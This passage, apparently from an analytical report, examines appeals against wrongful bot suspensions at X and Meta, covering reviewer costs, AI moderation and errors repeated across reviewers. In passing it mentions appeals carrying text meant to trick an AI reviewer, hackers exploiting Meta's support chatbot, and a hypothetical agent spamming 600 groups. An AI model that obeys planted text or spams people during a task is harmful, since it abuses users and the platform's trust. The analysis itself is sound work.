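The number of suspensions is uncertain even for X. Fernández's letter gives 465.9 million for the year to September 2024, under "Platform Manipulation and Spam", and 282.6 million for the following year, under a different heading. The first figure is barely higher than the 464 million X reported for the first half of 2024 alone, so the company's counts can't all measure the same thing. At 282.6 million suspensions a year, X would need about 800 reviewers working each day.

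The share who appeal matters most, because it could change the most. The table uses X's 2024 appeal rates for automated spam suspensions, which were 0.3% for English-language accounts and 10% for Spanish-language accounts. Those rates reflect an appeals process that few people expect to work. If a person read every appeal, more honest users would appeal, which is the purpose of the reform, but so would spammers, who can automate their appeals. Skeadas and colleagues point out that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, while human review is expensive. Sending ten thousand scripted appeals would cost a spammer almost nothing, but reviewing them would cost the platform $45,000.

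Ten minutes is a guess. Volunteers in the Botometer study spent 33 seconds on each account they labelled human, but a reviewer who has to check a shared device and read an explanation in Polish might need half an hour. On the other hand, Fernández told MPs that X takes many of these actions before the account has posted anything, and a reviewer could deal with an empty account in a minute.

Volume alone doesn't make appeals impossible. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU received 165 million appeals in two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms and all kinds of decisions. If X acted against accounts at its 2024 rate and 5% of them appealed, it would get about 110,000 appeals a day worldwide. The EU figure shows that companies can receive and answer that many appeals, but it doesn't show that people read them.

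Independent review is much further from working at this scale. Appeals Centre Europe (2026) received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, or about one for every 3,400 appeals that platforms in the EU handle in a year. Its monthly eligible cases grew ninefold over that year, but another ninefold rise would still leave it with a tiny share of appeals. An outside body of this size is better suited to reviewing difficult cases and checking a sample of platforms' decisions.

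### Who should get a human first?

Triage would cut the work more than any other change. Suppose that 1% of X's 800 million suspended accounts are at least a year old and show signs of real use, such as conversations with other established accounts. If a fifth of their owners appeal, X would get 1.6 million appeals a year from this group. About 270 reviewers working each day could spend half an hour on each one. Spending ten minutes on everyone would take eight times as many reviewers.

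The rule that Skeadas and colleagues propose is partly circular, though. They would give human review to accounts that people run, but whether a person runs the account is the question under appeal. If the platform answers it with the same signals that led to the flag, it will deny review to the people it has misjudged, such as Lena, who has hardly used her account, Diego, who never posted from his, or a newcomer with a week-old account.

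An account's age is also weak evidence that it is genuine. David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work against covert influence operations, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that dormant accounts had turned to Russia's invasion of Ukraine within about a week of its start. A rule that rewards old accounts makes them more valuable to the people who run these operations.

A platform could reduce both problems by letting people qualify in several ways, including some that don't depend on the original flag, such as a purchase or a passkey they set up long before. It should also send a random sample of the remaining appeals to human reviewers. Checking 1% of them, at ten minutes each, would take about 20 more reviewers a day. If reviewers kept finding real people in that sample, the platform would know that its triage was shutting them out.

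## What changes when AI makes and reviews the decisions?

A ten-minute human review costs a platform a few dollars, which adds up when thousands of people appeal every day. A language model could read the same appeal in seconds for far less, so a platform could afford to answer everybody, including spammers who send scripted appeals. This would help a person wrongly flagged as a bot only if the model could notice a mistake made by other software.

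### Meta's programme

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. It launched its AI support assistant worldwide at the same time. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and lets AI take the lead only where it has beaten the existing methods in every test.

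Meta also promised to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, but it worded the promise in two ways. According to its policy page, people make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". In the announcement, they "play a key role" in such appeals, which could mean much less, such as setting the rules that the software follows. Both versions concern permanent suspensions, so neither clearly covers temporary locks. People flagged as bots often face a selfie check first, and neither version clearly covers those who fail it and never reach an appeal.

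The Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. The newspaper's four unnamed sources said that the human share could fall by more than 90% for some types of content, and that the change might save billions of dollars a year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates this, because the 90% refers to some categories of work, not to jobs.

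Reports disagree about who handles appeals. 凤凰网 says people usually do. The Next Web says Meta announced in March that AI would handle more of them, and later laid off thousands of staff, including some who handled appeals. Both could be true if software sorts the appeals and a person approves the result, but Meta doesn't appear to publish the share of appeals that a person decides.

### What the 13% leaves out

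Meta's main evidence is that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the New York Times in July and again to the Guardian in November. It does not seem to have published the tests behind them or said how many mistakes its human reviewers make, so outsiders can't work out how many people the 13% represents.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 removals by reviewers are mistakes, and that the new system lowers this to 87. If Meta then removes 15% more posts, it will make about as many mistakes as before. That could easily happen, since a company that pays almost nothing for each extra review has good reason to review more.

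An AI system can also make fewer mistakes overall but more that affect some groups. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in English and 200 in other languages. An AI system that makes 640 in English and 230 in other languages makes 13% fewer overall, but people who write in other languages face 15% more.

The figures also concern a different kind of decision from flagging bots. Meta told the Guardian that they measure how well the systems enforce the rules "against violating content", which suggests posts and advertisements. A suspected bot may have posted nothing objectionable, and the evidence against it may consist of logins and timing, so a model that assesses posts better than a person doesn't necessarily assess login records better.

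Meta's regular reports offer a rough check. The share of removals that were wrong went from about 10% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8% or 9% by the end of June 2026, after language models had taken over much of the review work. That is at most a small improvement, and the figures again cover posts, not accounts. Meta moved to half-yearly reports in 2026 and published figures for the second half of 2025 that March. If it keeps to that schedule, outsiders won't see the effect of any errors from autumn 2026 until spring 2027.

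Two of Meta's early tests bear more directly on wrongly flagged people. In one, a system cut user reports about accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. It looks at profile details and posting patterns as well as names, which should help the Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg, who has years of posts about bankruptcy law. But these are reports of impostors that Meta missed, so the drop doesn't show whether he is less likely to be wrongly flagged.

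In the other test, AI stopped an account theft after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. Meta points out that a human reviewer might find each of these harmless. But someone who has just moved abroad might do all three in one afternoon, and Meta gave no figure for how often the system stops the rightful owner.

### What staff and users report

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much bleaker account on 25 November, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said some teams had only half to two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee had tried to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed.

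Another employee said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help, "especially if it's a highly nuanced case". This is a serious problem for flagged users, since personal contacts and publicity have helped people when the appeal form did not. It results from the staff cuts, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

The employees were anonymous and worked for a company that was cutting jobs like theirs, so they had reason to be unhappy with the AI. They gave no error counts. Meta denies that the system is dysfunctional and repeated its 13% and 10% figures. Both accounts may be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average while leaving nobody to review the unusual cases.

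Language coverage is a clearer point of conflict. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Coverage means only that a system can process a language, and Meta gives no accuracy figure for it. The remaining 2% would be more than 100 million people.

A reviewer who relies on automatic translation could read an honest appeal as its opposite. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that, during Brazil's election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the country's electoral court about Meta's automatic translation. The campaign said it had turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!", a comment about Lula's opponent, into "Flávio future president!!" The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" are similar. The case concerned translation and restricted reach, not bots.

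The court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring either and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures for the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. So Meta can assign a person to a case quickly when a court is monitoring it, but Talon Doak, the Calgary DJ, waited 130 days without an answer.

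Many users believe that no person reads their appeals. Political Bytes (2026), an unsigned news digest and a weak source, reports that Meta refused one woman's appeal within six minutes. Meta had accused her of child exploitation, not of being a bot, and she had come to doubt that it employed any people at all. A hurried person could look at a case in six minutes, so the speed alone doesn't show that the refusal was automated. The Next Web reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

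Meta says its older tools banned the accounts in the New York Times report. That is plausible, since Camille Hanson, the English teacher, lost hers in the month of the announcement, but it doesn't explain why the appeal failed. If the new tools make fewer mistakes, Meta could run them over its old bans and review every account they wouldn't have banned. It doesn't seem to have announced any such check.

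### What an AI reviewer could do better

Lena, the invented bicycle repairer, would explain in her appeal that she shares a tablet with two other volunteers from her cycling club. An older classifier works from a fixed list of measurements, so it couldn't use her explanation. A language model could read it, in Polish if she preferred, and compare it with the tablet's login history. She could then answer a follow-up question from the model, such as who uses the tablet on weekdays, while she was still at her screen.

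A person could do all this too, but probably not within a minute or for everyone. Speed matters a great deal to someone who depends on an account, such as a DJ in festival season. An AI reviewer also doesn't get tired, though it may keep repeating the same mistake.

People aren't always better reviewers than AI. When Ben Moran offered a volunteer Reddit moderator the layered file behind the disputed picture, the moderator dismissed the offer. A model instructed to open the file would at least have examined it.

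### When the reviewer repeats the mistake

The benefit of a second opinion depends on how often it goes wrong in the same cases as the first. Call that chance q. For people who did nothing wrong and who appeal,

number restored = number wrongly suspended × (1 − q)

Suppose a platform has wrongly suspended 1,000 people and all of them appeal. An independent reviewer who misses 20% of the mistakes restores 800 accounts. A reviewer that repeats the first system's mistake in 70% of cases restores 300.

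The reviewer that tends to agree with the first system can easily look better than the independent one. Suppose the platform has also rightly suspended 9,000 accounts, and their owners appeal too. The independent reviewer is again right 80% of the time, so it wrongly restores 1,800 of them. The other reviewer keeps all 9,000 suspended.

| Reviewer | Real people restored, of 1,000 | Abusive accounts restored, of 9,000 | Decisions that are correct |
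|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right in 80% of cases | 800 | 1,800 | 80% |
| Repeats 70% of the first system's mistakes | 300 | 0 | 93% |
| Independent, with a person checking each reversal | 800 | 0 | 98% |

A company that chose its reviewer by overall accuracy would choose the one in the second row, and 700 real people would stay locked out. Any claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people could have a similar problem, because it covers all cases, but an appeal matters mostly in the cases the first system got wrong.

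The third row optimistically assumes that the person never errs. That person would review only the 2,600 accounts that the independent reviewer wanted to restore. At ten minutes each, this would take about 430 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000 appeals. However, the table also shows 200 people whom the AI reviewer missed, and nobody would ever look at their appeals.

AI-text detectors provide real evidence that errors pile up on the same people. In Weixin Liang's 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays. If each detector had made its mistakes independently of the others, all seven would have flagged the same essay about three times:

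91 × 0.61⁷ ≈ 2.9

All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. A student who wrote one of them could have appealed from one detector to the other six and lost every time. These were early detectors that judged essays rather than accounts, but the same thing could happen wherever different programs respond to similar features.

Two systems at one company would probably have even more in common. They may use the same signals and learn from the same past decisions, including wrongly rejected appeals. A reviewer that starts from the first verdict may also tend to accept it, as people tend to accept a computer's answer.

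People and software seem to make different mistakes. In the small DartPost experiment, participants and detectors agreed about as often as chance would predict, and combining their verdicts worked better than using either alone. This is weak evidence for having a person review the software's decisions.

A platform could measure q fairly easily using accounts that it suspended, later found to be genuine and restored. It could give the AI reviewer those cases as they stood on the day of the appeal, without the outcome, and count how many appeals it refuses. X could use the cases from its faulty spam filter in March. The result would probably be too favourable, because mistakes that have already been noticed tend to be the easier ones to catch. Neither Meta nor X appears to have published such a test.

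There is very little independent research on this question. The 2026 figures on language models as reviewers come from Meta, and the criticism comes mainly from Meta's staff and users. In an October report, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated moderation works or how they test it. Wallace reports that the institute wrote that relying on automated moderation during a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition".

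### Evidence and the power to act

An AI reviewer that sees only the text of an appeal can judge only whether the story is plausible. A spammer can use a language model to write a very plausible story, perhaps one about a shared tablet like Lena's. Her explanation counts as evidence only if the reviewer can check it against the login records. Giving the AI access to those records is risky, because an appeal comes from a stranger and may contain text meant to trick the model.

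Letting the software restore accounts raises the same difficulty. Jasmine Ault of Toronto could reach only chatbots that did not solve her problem. A chatbot with more power could have let her back in, but in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts. Letting AI undo only its own company's actions would be safer. If it lifts a suspension without changing the email address, password or phone number, a thief gains no access unless they had already taken over the account.

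EU law does not let platforms use software alone to grant or refuse appeals, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Software could still recommend within minutes that an account be restored, subject to staff approval, while a person examines every proposed refusal in full. That would be better for flagged people than having staff approve refusals quickly and examine restorations in full.

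Small communities have used software to moderate for years. Many Reddit forums run AutoModerator, which removes posts according to rules written by volunteer moderators. The volunteers can read those rules, reverse a removal and change the rule that caused it. A ban applies to only one forum. If a language model replaced the rules, nobody could read its reasoning in the same way, but a volunteer could still overrule it. Meta users have no volunteer to contact if an AI reviewer refuses to restore their account.

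### Right about the software, wrong about the person

Meta changed its explanation for the No Kings Instagram suspension of 17 October. That day, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said the cause was a tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in intense bursts that "resembled automated bot traffic", according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

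By this explanation, Meta's security system had correctly detected software. The tool may have been an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person approving each step. Stone did not say which tool was used, who was running it or why. Meta still called the suspension an error and apologised, because the account belonged to a real protest movement.

An appeal based on Meta's first explanation would not have addressed the real one. The organisers would have shown that people wrote the posts, but the account was flagged for what it had read. They could hardly have guessed this, because reading doesn't show on a public page.

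The case is also the best evidence that an automated reviewer can correct an automated mistake. Meta says an automated review found about an hour after the removal that the account should have stayed up. The page disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. and was visible again some 90 minutes later, but the organisers could not get back in until 5:33 p.m. It is unclear whether the review would have happened so soon if nobody had been complaining about the removal.

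Meta could have stopped the tool without hiding the page, by logging out the session that was reading too fast or by slowing its requests, as websites do with a busy internet address. The followers who looked for protest news that afternoon and the posts that Meta hid from them had nothing to do with the tool.

### What the platforms allow

Suppose Lena tells an AI agent to announce her charity bicycle ride and answer questions while she rides. Platforms use different tests to decide whether such software is acceptable.

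| Platform | What the company has said it looks for | What could happen to Lena |
|---|---|---|
| X | A human "tapping the screen" | Suspension, if X applies the warning literally |
| Reddit | A person who is present, whatever tools they use | A check that she is there, which she would miss while cycling |
| Google | Bots that create or use accounts for abuse, such as spam | Nothing, unless the agent spams |
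| Meta, in the No Kings case | Reading too fast to be a person | Nothing at a normal pace, or suspension if the agent reads in bursts |

These tests come from executives' remarks, one help page and one incident, so they are not complete rules. They still disagree on the basic question of whether to flag an account because no person is touching the screen. Lena's agent would do the same work on every platform, but only X's test would flag it for that reason.

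Meta's terms of service forbid collecting data by automated means without its permission, so on a strict reading the No Kings tool would have broken them. Meta apologised anyway, which was sensible but leaves users without a clear limit on which tools they can use. "Four times the normal rate" is a weak guide too, because a volunteer checking thousands of messages on a protest day may also read far more than normal.

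X's test would be hard to apply fairly. It would treat a person who uses an agent because a tremor makes a touchscreen difficult the same as a spammer, and a spammer could easily pass it by paying somebody to tap. Reddit's question, whether a person is present, is closer to what most users want to know, but a person may be present and still let an agent write every word.

### What an appeal would have to decide

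Before considering what penalty fits, a reviewer would have to find out whether Lena authorised the agent, what it did, and whether that broke a rule she could have known about. Asking whether the owner is human doesn't settle such a case, because the agent clearly isn't human even though Lena is.

Sometimes the agent will have done real harm. Suppose Lena tells hers to "let every cycling group know", and it posts to 600 groups in an hour. She didn't mean to spam anyone, so a permanent suspension would treat her like a professional spammer when she isn't one. But ignoring the incident would leave the groups to deal with the spam. The platform could instead remove the posts, disconnect the agent and give her back the account, then suspend her if it happened again.

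A platform would need records that separate the owner's actions from the agent's. The two can look identical, because an agent may log in with its owner's password from its owner's computer. If agents identified themselves and showed that a real person stood behind them, as the proposal for personhood credentials suggests, a platform could block an agent without affecting the person's access. But people would identify their agents only if it was safe to do so. Under a rule like X's, labeling an agent would mean admitting a violation, so users who hid their agents would do better than users who declared them.

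AI agents will also write the appeals. A suspended user could have an agent file one within hours, in the language the reviewers know best and with the relevant logs attached. This would help people who now give up, including those who can't read the notice, but it would help spammers at least as much. Reviewers could no longer tell from an appeal's style who sent it. The platform's AI would be reading arguments written by the user's AI, and only the underlying records could show which of the two was right.
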